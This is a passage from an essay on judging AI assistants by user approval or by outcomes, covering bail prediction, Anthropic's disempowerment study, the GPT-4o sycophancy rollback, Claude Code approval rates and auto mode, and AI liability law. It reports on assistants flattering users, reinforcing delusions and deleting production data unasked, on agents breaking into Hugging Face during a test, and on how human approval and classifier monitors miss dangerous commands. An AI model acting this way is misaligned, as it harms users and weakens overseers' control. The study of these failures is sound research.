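That is closer to the truth than 90% but still too high, because the weights correct for familiarity but not for the phone calls. The method also fails when people never accept a certain kind of output. When they accept it 1% of the time, each result counts 100 times, so a few lucky results can distort the estimate.

### The bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies how New York City judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Jailed defendants can't miss their court date, so the records show only how released defendants behaved. This is known as the selective labels problem. Releasing a defendant corresponds to accepting an output, and jailing one corresponds to rejecting it.

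The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases to predict who would fail to appear in court. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court. In a simulation, following the algorithm's ranking could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

These figures depend on a guess about defendants whom judges jailed but the algorithm would release. The simulation assumes they would behave like released defendants with similar records, but a judge may have seen something in the courtroom that isn't in the data. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, and used the algorithm to choose which of them to jail until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. This comparison doesn't involve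 guessing about jailed defendants, and it also favoured the algorithm.

The method works because the courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random. A company that gives its hardest decisions to its most experienced manager would have to adjust for that before using the same method. The study also can't show that the judges were wrong by their own standards, since they may have cared about things other than missed court dates and crime, such as a defendant's job or family.

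### Refusing what one cannot understand

People reject some correct outputs because nobody understands them. MONA gives up some performance for this reason, and the same limit applies to any agent whose overseer has to approve each action. The argument for accepting this loss is that an overseer who can't follow an output often can't tell whether it is brilliant or disastrous. AlphaGo played move 37 and move 79 within four days of each other, and an overseer who accepted whatever it proposed would have accepted both.

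People also accept bad advice from systems they trust. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors trained in using AI. Those given advice with deliberate errors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those given sound advice. Routinely accepting unexplained outputs would also give a system rewarded for acceptance less incentive to explain its outputs, and would make a harmful plan easier to hide.

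Refusing an output isn't always the cautious choice. A patient whose doctor dismisses a correct diagnosis goes without the right treatment. Understanding is also an unreliable test, since people often follow an argument without noticing that it is false. A long record of good results can justify trust without an explanation, as it does for drugs that worked for decades before anyone knew why. Refusal prevents that record from building up and stops the overseer from learning. After AlphaGo's fourth game, the Go professional Song Taegon said that players had begun to rethink moves they used to consider bad. They could do so only because AlphaGo had been free to play those moves.

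The argument for rejecting an output seems stronger when a mistake would be irreversible, or when the system can influence the records people use to judge it. The argument is weak in Go, where a bad move can lose only one game and no player can alter the score. In the many cases between these, a small trial is often better than accepting or rejecting the output outright. The manufacturer could place one modest order with an unfamiliar supplier to find out whether the assistant was right before depending on it.

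## Records from deployed assistants

Records of assistants in public use can reveal serious harms that trials have to avoid. They cover far more people than any trial, and those people had real relationships and files at stake. But a company usually sees only the conversation and sometimes a rating, so it has to infer what happened afterwards.

### Searching conversations for signs of harm

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for *disempowerment*, which they define as having false beliefs, making value judgments that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's own values. A conversation seldom reveals what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each of these:

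- *Beliefs*: Claude confirms a user's suspicion that their family is spying on them.
- *Value judgments*: a user asks whether their partner is a bad person and accepts Claude's verdict.
- *Actions*: Claude writes a user's messages to a romantic interest, and the user sends them unchanged.

A small model first discarded conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in each as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic estimates that severe potential occurs in about 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

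More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The figure therefore doesn't show that the classifier reliably distinguishes mild cases from moderate ones, which the comparison with users' ratings depends on.

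### How users rated these conversations

For the ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The table shows how the flagged conversations compared with that average.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it actually happened |
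|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | above average | above average |
| Value judgments | above average | below average |
| Actions | above average | below average |

Across subject areas, people liked conversations that had the potential to mislead them. The lower ratings in the last column seem to show users correcting their first impressions in hindsight. Some users sent a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say that they regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me".

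But the method partly produces this reversal. The classifier treats an expression of regret as a sign that the distortion happened, and people who regret following advice are likely to click thumbs down. This group wouldn't include someone who sent a scripted message and was happy with the result, or someone who regretted it but never returned to the conversation. The low ratings are therefore little evidence of how often scripted messages turn out badly. The evidence on value judgments is even weaker, because Sharma and colleagues found no real example to check that classifier against, and it detected no cases in the 1.5 million conversations.

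False beliefs are the exception, as ratings in these cases stayed above average. In one group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. They suffered financial losses, isolation and legal trouble, yet most still held these beliefs. The high ratings, too, partly reflect how cases were identified, since the signs of a distorted belief include thanking Claude for opening one's eyes.

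Even so, these cases are a severe form of the problem noted earlier, that a later rating doesn't help when the assistant has changed the person who gives it. A user who believes their family is spying on them may take a relative's angry reply as further proof. Training on this user's hindsight feedback would probably still reward the harmful advice.

### Other explanations for the high ratings

Timing could partly explain why users preferred flagged conversations. The share of positive ratings rose from about 74% in late 2024 to about 83% a year later, and the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the same period. Flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall, but the comparison uses one average for the whole period.

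Suppose, for example, that half the ratings come from an early period, when 75% of ratings are positive and 2% of conversations are flagged, and half from a later period, when 83% of ratings are positive and 6% of conversations are flagged. Within each period, users rate flagged conversations the same as the rest. Overall, 79% of ratings are positive, but the share for flagged conversations is (2 × 75 + 6 × 83) / 8 = 81%. A gap of a few points could therefore appear even if users have no preference for being misled.

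Sharma and colleagues point out further limits. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. People who click the buttons may differ from those who don't, and they probably click mostly when an answer is especially good or bad. The cause of the rise over time is also unclear. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or complaints about simple errors may have become rarer as the models improved.

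A test of a preference model, or reward model, avoids some of these problems because it compares answers to the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, and collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then picked the answer that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets of candidates, which imitates increasingly strong training. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The preference model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it didn't simply reproduce users' taste for these conversations, but it didn't protect against them either.

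One example from this test also raises doubts about the "disempowering" label. An overwhelmed user who hadn't eaten all day asked the assistant to "just decide for me" what to do first. Both answers recommended eating and then going back to a report that was due. The preference model favoured the answer that gave plain instructions over the one that handed the decision back to the user. The grader counted the plain instructions as disempowering, but many people would be glad of them even after thinking it over. Some of the apparent preference for disempowerment may therefore be a reasonable preference for a direct answer.

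The trials of flattering advice support the basic finding, since they assigned the assistant's style at random and people still rated the flattering version higher. The conversation records add evidence about rare, severe cases that would not have been allowed in a trial.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

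OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

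The company then tested the model in several ways:

- Standard tests of abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- In an *A/B test*, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their responses with everyone else's, people seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

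Users approved of the model but testers were uneasy about it, and OpenAI chose to release it, starting on Thursday, 24 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

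The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will usually do well in a test that counts them. DeepMind avoided this problem in its test-writing experiment by keeping back reliable tests.

The episode was a failure of approval, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days, too soon to know whether any of the impulsive decisions had turned out badly. The critics judged the answers themselves, as the users in the A/B test had. The difference was in who judged and what they looked for, since OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy. The episode is therefore better evidence against relying on the average user's immediate reaction than against judging outputs before their results are known.

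How much the thumbs ratings contributed is also uncertain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't separate their effect from that of the other changes. It still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. They are therefore a good way to find errors, but training a model to avoid a thumbs-down would still encourage it to agree with people.

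### The standards that developers state

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says that an answer is acceptable just because the user likes it. OpenAI lists whether users like an answer as one consideration, alongside whether it is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the *Model Spec*, the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. After the GPT-4o episode, the company committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests show that users like the model.

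Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is more explicit about the conflict, warning that telling people what they want to hear may harm their long-term wellbeing. It adds that, under the constitution Anthropic has written for Claude, good guidance should also be honest and preserve the user's autonomy.

The stated concern for wellbeing resembles the outcome standard, but honesty and autonomy limit how an assistant may pursue it. Suppose a user wants to leave a steady job to become an actor, and the assistant expects this to go badly. If only the result mattered, the assistant could exaggerate the risks to stop them. Honesty rules that out, and respecting autonomy means the assistant gives a frank assessment and lets the user decide.

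In practice, Anthropic assesses Claude's responses rather than users' long-term wellbeing. Its researchers examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. They used a classifier that checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

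Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. Anthropic defines good guidance partly by its long-term effects, but the training signal was still a judgment made before anyone acted on the answer, by an AI applying written principles rather than by the user.

A definition and a training signal can reasonably use different standards, but someone needs to check that they agree. Sycophancy in relationship advice fell by half from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, as measured by an automatic grader. That isn't evidence that anyone's relationship improved, and a model that had only learned to sound frank might also score well. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from conversation records whether Claude changed anyone's mind or how people acted on its advice, and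 suggests interviewing people afterwards.

### Approving what an agent does

Agents that act on a computer provide a more literal test of approval, because many ask for permission before each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands and change files on a user's machine. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks.

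A 97% approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If only 2 in 1,000 commands are dangerous, a reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.8%. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

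Approval this unreliable is very weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 commands are dangerous and that people approve 970 of every 1,000, including 86.4% of the dangerous ones. About 1.73 of the 970 approved commands are then dangerous, so asking the user reduces the rate only from 2 per 1,000 to 1.8 per 1,000.

These figures also weaken an argument for approving actions one at a time. In the earlier example of a ten-step harmful plan, if mistakes were independent, an overseer who wrongly approved 20% of steps would almost never let the whole plan through. At the testers' error rate of 86.4%, the whole plan would get through 23% of the time, and at the late-session rate of 95%, about 60%. Smaller steps give the overseer more chances to object, but they also mean more requests, and people seem to pay less attention as the number of requests grows. People may look at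 plans more carefully because there are fewer of them. Plans may also need more correction than single commands.

Anthropic used this evidence to justify *auto mode*, in which a classifier allows or blocks each action so that the user doesn't have to. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have helped very little. However, the comparison includes only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones the classifier or the people would have stopped. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose.

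Records of real use give some idea of what assistants' actions led to. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each action did and how clearly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the assistant did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database (one that a live service depends on).

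This measure sensibly combines results with what the user wanted, but the comparison is less convincing than the experiment. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. If they flagged many auto mode sessions in which the classifier had already prevented the harm, that alone would make the rate for auto mode look low. Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product, although it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

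Independent evidence also indicates that people often approve actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users encounter more problems and more approval requests. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentage may not apply to developers in general.

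Many users also approve actions in advance. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some may be supervising it instead of approving each step.

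The approval-time standard is hard to apply to standing permission. A user who allows every command that starts with "python" has accepted a category of actions, and may never see the one that deletes their photographs. Whether they approved of the deletion depends on whether permission for the category counts as approval of everything in it.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. They traced the causes to the AI model (in 168 reports), the software that carries out its commands (in 218) and the user who reviews its requests for approval, and some reports had more than one cause. In reports that made clear whether the user had noticed the harm, 83% of users had noticed immediately, 10% had noticed later and 8% were still unaware. Unnoticed harm is less likely to be reported publicly,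 so its true share is probably higher.

Results therefore tend to arrive much sooner for coding agents than for personal advice, which makes the outcome standard more practical for coding agents. But in 40% of the reports that showed whether the user could recover from the damage, the user couldn't. A developer could still learn from such a case, but too late to help the person who lost the files.

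Zhong and colleagues propose holding back an agent's changes until the user has seen their effects and accepted them. The user would then approve a result they can still undo, instead of a command whose result they have to guess. This works for files, but not for a password the agent has already sent to someone else.

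## The law's two standards: negligence and strict liability

When an AI agent deletes files that nobody can recover, a court may have to decide who pays for the loss. Under *negligence*, people who cause harm pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, given the risks a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen. Under *strict liability*, they pay no matter how careful they were.

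Strict liability resembles the outcome standard. Negligence is closer to evidence-relative rightness than to the approval-time standard, because it depends on what someone could have known when they acted, and a court decides that instead of the principal. The principal's approval matters mainly as consent, because someone who knowingly accepts a risk often can't sue if the harm occurs. In the worked example, the principal heard that option A had a 5% chance of losing 40 and took it, so a claim against the assistant's provider would probably fail. If the real risk was 15%, the principal never agreed to it and would have a much better case.

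Courts can also find a company negligent even though the user was happy with the output at the time. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying tickets. Moffatt bought tickets, but the airline refused him the discount because its policy didn't allow retroactive claims. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

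### The Hand formula

The best-known test of how much care is reasonable comes from an American judge, Learned Hand. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, considered a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand compared the burden of keeping someone aboard, B, with the probability that the barge would break loose, P, multiplied by the injury this would cause, L. Leaving it unattended was negligent if

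B < P × L.

He decided that someone should have been aboard during daytime working hours, so the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss.

Suppose the assistant's provider can halve the chance of the loss, from 5% to 2.5%, by running a check before recommending A. This reduces the expected loss by 0.025 × 40 = 1. The table shows what the provider would owe if the loss then occurred, leaving aside the principal's consent.

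| What the provider did | Negligent? | Owes under negligence | Owes under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a check that costs 0.5 | yes | 40 | 40 |
| Ran a check that costs 0.5 | no | 0 | 40 |
| Skipped a check that costs 2 | no | 0 | 40 |

Strict liability only moves the loss of 40 from the principal to the provider. The expensive check still isn't worth running, because the provider would spend 2 to avoid paying 1 on average.

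Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's test differs somewhat from the one modern economists use. Read literally, Hand's test compares the cost of the check with the whole expected loss of 2, so it would require a check that costs 1.5 but reduces that loss by only 1. Economists compare the cost with the reduction in the expected loss, so their test would not require the check.

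The result can also depend on what the provider would recommend after finding a problem. If it would recommend option C, which guarantees a gain of 5, each loss it prevents is worth 45 and the check saves 1.125. Skipping a check that costs 1.1 would then be negligent, but it wouldn't be if the provider would recommend doing nothing.

Another dispute is whether to add up small costs across many people. Suppose a warning would annoy a million users, at a cost of one cent each, and would spare one user an expected loss of $2,000. The total burden of $10,000 exceeds that loss, so the usual formula doesn't require the warning. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* argues for comparing burdens and losses person by person, starting with the largest of each. One cent is much less than $2,000, so on this version the provider should show the warning. The dispute matters a lot for assistants with many users,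 because a tiny inconvenience to each user can add up to more than one person's serious injury.

Courts also have to estimate P after the accident, when hindsight bias can inflate it, as in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment. If hindsight doubles the apparent odds, a 5% risk looks like 9.5%. The check then seems to save about 1.9, so a provider that sensibly skipped a check costing 1.5 looks negligent. Strict liability avoids this error because the court doesn't have to decide what the provider should have foreseen.

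### Shavell's comparison

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell works out how the two rules affect behaviour, assuming that the parties are indifferent to risk and that the legal system costs nothing to run. If only the injurer can prevent the accident, both rules lead to the same care. Under negligence, a provider can escape liability by running the check that costs 0.5, and under strict liability, it runs the check because doing so saves 1.

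The two rules can lead to different amounts of an activity. Suppose an AI agent's mistakes harm strangers, and each extra use is worth 0.8 to the company and its customer together after they have paid for the check. The remaining 2.5% risk of a mistake causes strangers an average of 1 in harm per use, so each extra use does 0.2 more harm than good. Under negligence, the company owes nothing because it ran the check, so it keeps selling. Under strict liability, it would have to charge more than customers would pay, so it stops.

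This advantage shrinks when the victims are customers who understand the risk, because they will pay less for a riskier product. Users of AI assistants, like the shoppers misled about televisions, often don't understand it. Strict liability also has a drawback when victims can affect the danger. A user who knows that the provider will pay for deleted files has less reason to back them up, so a court might reduce the payment if the user was careless. But the threat of a reduced payment doesn't discourage the user from running the agent too often. Shavell proved that no rule based only on how careful each side was can give both sides the right incentive to limit how much they do.

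Shavell's comparison changes when a company can't pay for the harm, which he discusses as the *judgment-proof problem* in his later *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*. Suppose a start-up has only 15 to lose, while the possible harm is still 40. Under strict liability, skipping the check costs it 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 on average, and running it costs 0.5 + 0.025 × 15 = 0.875, so it skips the check. Under negligence it runs the check, because spending 0.5 frees it from liability. A company with less than 10 skips the check under either rule. Negligence can therefore lead companies to take more care when their assets are small relative to the harm they might do, though victims then bear the losses from accidents that still happen. Compulsory insurance is one remedy, at least if the insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones.

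*Precaution v. avoidance* finds that negligence also works better than strict liability when injurers can spend money on avoiding liability as well as on taking care. For an AI company, avoiding liability could mean keeping fewer records of what its agents did. A company that has taken proper care has less reason to do this under negligence, because the records would clear it.

American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues that the second condition is a mistake, since a common activity can be just as dangerous and does more harm in total. If courts keep that condition, AI companies could more easily avoid strict liability as more people use their agents.

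### Protecting decisions from hindsight

When shareholders sue a company's directors over a decision that lost money, American courts usually apply the *business judgment rule*. They presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. Unless the shareholders overturn that presumption, the court doesn't ask whether the decision was wise. The rule would protect a board that studied A and C carefully, chose A and lost 40. It would also protect a board that studied them carefully and chose a somewhat worse bet, which makes it more lenient than negligence.

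The rule doesn't excuse a careless process, even if the result is good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent when they agreed to sell the company. They had decided in about two hours, without reading the agreement, though the price was almost 50% above the market price.

One reason for the rule is that courts judge business risks badly in hindsight. Another is that shareholders can own many companies, so they benefit when each takes sensible risks. The second reason could also apply to an AI agent that places thousands of small orders for a large firm. It applies much less well to medical advice, because a patient can't offset a bad result with another patient's good one. The rule covers directors, not AI developers, but a developer could borrow the method by recording what its assistant knew and which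 options it considered.

### When a product is defective

Companies that sell products face what lawyers call strict liability, but the injured person usually has to show that the product was defective. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of US law distinguishes three kinds of defect:

- A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle. The maker pays however carefully it worked.
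- A *design defect* exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.
- A *warning defect* exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced such a risk.

Since every copy of an AI model is the same, most claims about models concern their design or warnings. The test for these claims is close to negligence, because a court weighs foreseeable risks against the cost of reducing them. Courts in some states instead ask whether a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test is hard to apply to a chatbot when people disagree about what it can do.

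In a design claim over OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a claimant could point to the previous version as the reasonable alternative, since OpenAI restored it within days. They would still have to prove that the flattery caused an injury. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would classify the most advanced AI models as products and list factors for deciding whether one is defective.

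Some laws also excuse a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product was sold. European law has allowed this defence since 1985. It makes the evidence at the time relevant even under strict liability, but the standard is the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible then, regardless of what the maker knew. The defence might protect a developer whose model failed in a way no researcher had imagined. OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 didn't measure sycophancy, but the defence would be weak in that case because researchers had been studying the problem since at least 2022.

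### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI systems, counts as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the Austrian government hadn't yet put a bill before parliament. A directive doesn't bind private companies directly, so Austrian courts would have to keep applying existing law until parliament acts.

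The directive still requires a defect, which it defines by the safety that people are entitled to expect, but it makes claims easier. A court can presume a defect or its effects if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. Januschewsky explains that a maker can also be liable for faulty updates, or for failing to issue security updates, while it still controls the software. This partly solves the problem of choosing when to judge the product, since the maker's responsibility doesn't end at the sale.

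But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. If an agent deleted a family's photographs because of a defect, the family could claim for the resulting financial loss, but a business that lost its production database could not use these rules. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. ActuIA contrasts this with JPMorgan's terms, which leave losses caused by its agent with the client. The loss of 40 in the worked example would therefore fall outside the directive if it was purely financial.

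A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims based on fault by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it expected no agreement. The debate has since reopened. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for new rules. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

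### American cases

The best-known US ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in a case against Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

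That distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a car. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. A reply that encourages a delusion expresses ideas, but it may also result from training the model on users' approval. Under a design claim, a court could look at how the company chose between approval and outcomes as its training signal.

States have begun to sue as well. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages. A claim that a company misled people about safety depends mainly on what the company said and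 knew at the time, though the injuries drew attention to the claim.

California sued in November over a different kind of harm. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which had not approved their actions. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability is also central to negligence. The claims in these suits are still allegations.

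### The case for strict liability and its critics

The law professor Gabriel Weil made the most developed argument for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He thinks courts should treat the training and use of advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. Under negligence, a victim has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, but nobody yet knows a reliable precaution against some dangerous behaviours. In those cases the developer would owe nothing, and would have too little reason to delay release or pay for research into better safeguards.

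Weil also proposes extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal the danger of a disaster too large for any company to pay for. Suppose releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, an expected cost of $1 million. If there is also a 1% chance of a smaller accident that reveals the danger, adding $100 million to the damages for that accident would make the developer face the same expected cost before release. To set the amount, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which partly answers the judgment-proof problem.

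Critics of strict liability object that developers would pay for the harm their systems do without receiving all the benefits. If a service brings society 3 in benefits and 2 in expected harm, but its developer earns only 1, strict liability would stop a service that does more good than harm. Governments could subsidise such services, though they would first have to identify them. Bryan Choi, another law professor, argued in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that negligence is better because it puts the conduct of the people who build and manage AI systems under scrutiny. This seems an advantage, because a strict liability ruling can establish that a product caused harm without revealing which decision at the company should have been different.

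Others would rely more on existing law. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft bill that combines transparency requirements with accountability under the common law, the rules that judges develop through individual cases. LawAI, a legal research institute, told Congress that existing liability law will work well in some respects, but warned that it may penalise the wrong actors and leave victims uncompensated. It also warned that courts may adapt too slowly because they can consider only the cases before them.

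The argument for strict liability seems strongest when an agent harms strangers, who never accepted the risk and can do little to reduce it. It is weaker when a well-informed user takes a sensible risk by following an assistant's advice.

### Bills in Congress

Several US proposals focus on harm to strangers. The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) would create federal safety requirements for the most advanced AI systems. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Targeted News Service dates the full discussion draft to 2 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their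 models take against third parties. If this applies however careful the developer was, it would be strict liability in the situation where Shavell's argument supports it most. A user who loses money on an assistant's advice isn't a third party, so the clause probably wouldn't help them.

Another draft, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would apply product liability to AI nationwide.

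The RISE Act would move in the opposite direction, since its stated purpose is to give certain AI developers immunity from civil liability (AIP, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, 2025). The Independent reported that developers would have to disclose how their systems work, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use the systems would stay liable for errors. Keeping professionals liable makes sense if they can catch the system's mistakes, but in the trial described earlier, even doctors trained in using AI did much worse when its advice contained deliberate errors.

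| Proposal | Effect on liability | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |
| CLAIM Act | Easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for developers and operators when AI agents hack | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal right to sue developers and deployers | Introduced in the Senate |
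| RISE Act | Immunity for developers that meet disclosure rules | Introduced in the Senate |

None of these bills is law. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Paying for harm and doing wrong

Liability determines who pays for a harm, and someone may have to pay for a choice that was right. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted sensibly, since the ship might have been lost if it had left. The court still made the ship's owner pay $500 for the damage, because the ship had been saved at the dock owner's expense. A company could likewise compensate someone for its agent's mistake without concluding that the agent should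 act differently next time.

Treating liability payments as a training signal could make an assistant worse. Suppose a provider pays for its users' losses but receives no share of their gains. Recommending A costs the provider 2 on average and recommending C costs it nothing, so it would train the assistant to recommend C, which is worth 2.5 less to the principal. Refusing to give financial advice would also cost it nothing. Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes order unnecessary tests for a similar reason. Negligence creates less of this pressure, because a provider that states the odds correctly is unlikely to be held liable for recommending A unless hindsight misleads the court.

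Bad advice that does no harm can also escape liability. If the assistant states a 15% risk as 5% and the principal gains 10 anyway, the principal has no loss to claim for. The provider would learn of the error from a court only after somebody lost money, whereas a reviewer who checked the stated odds could find it the first time the assistant made it.
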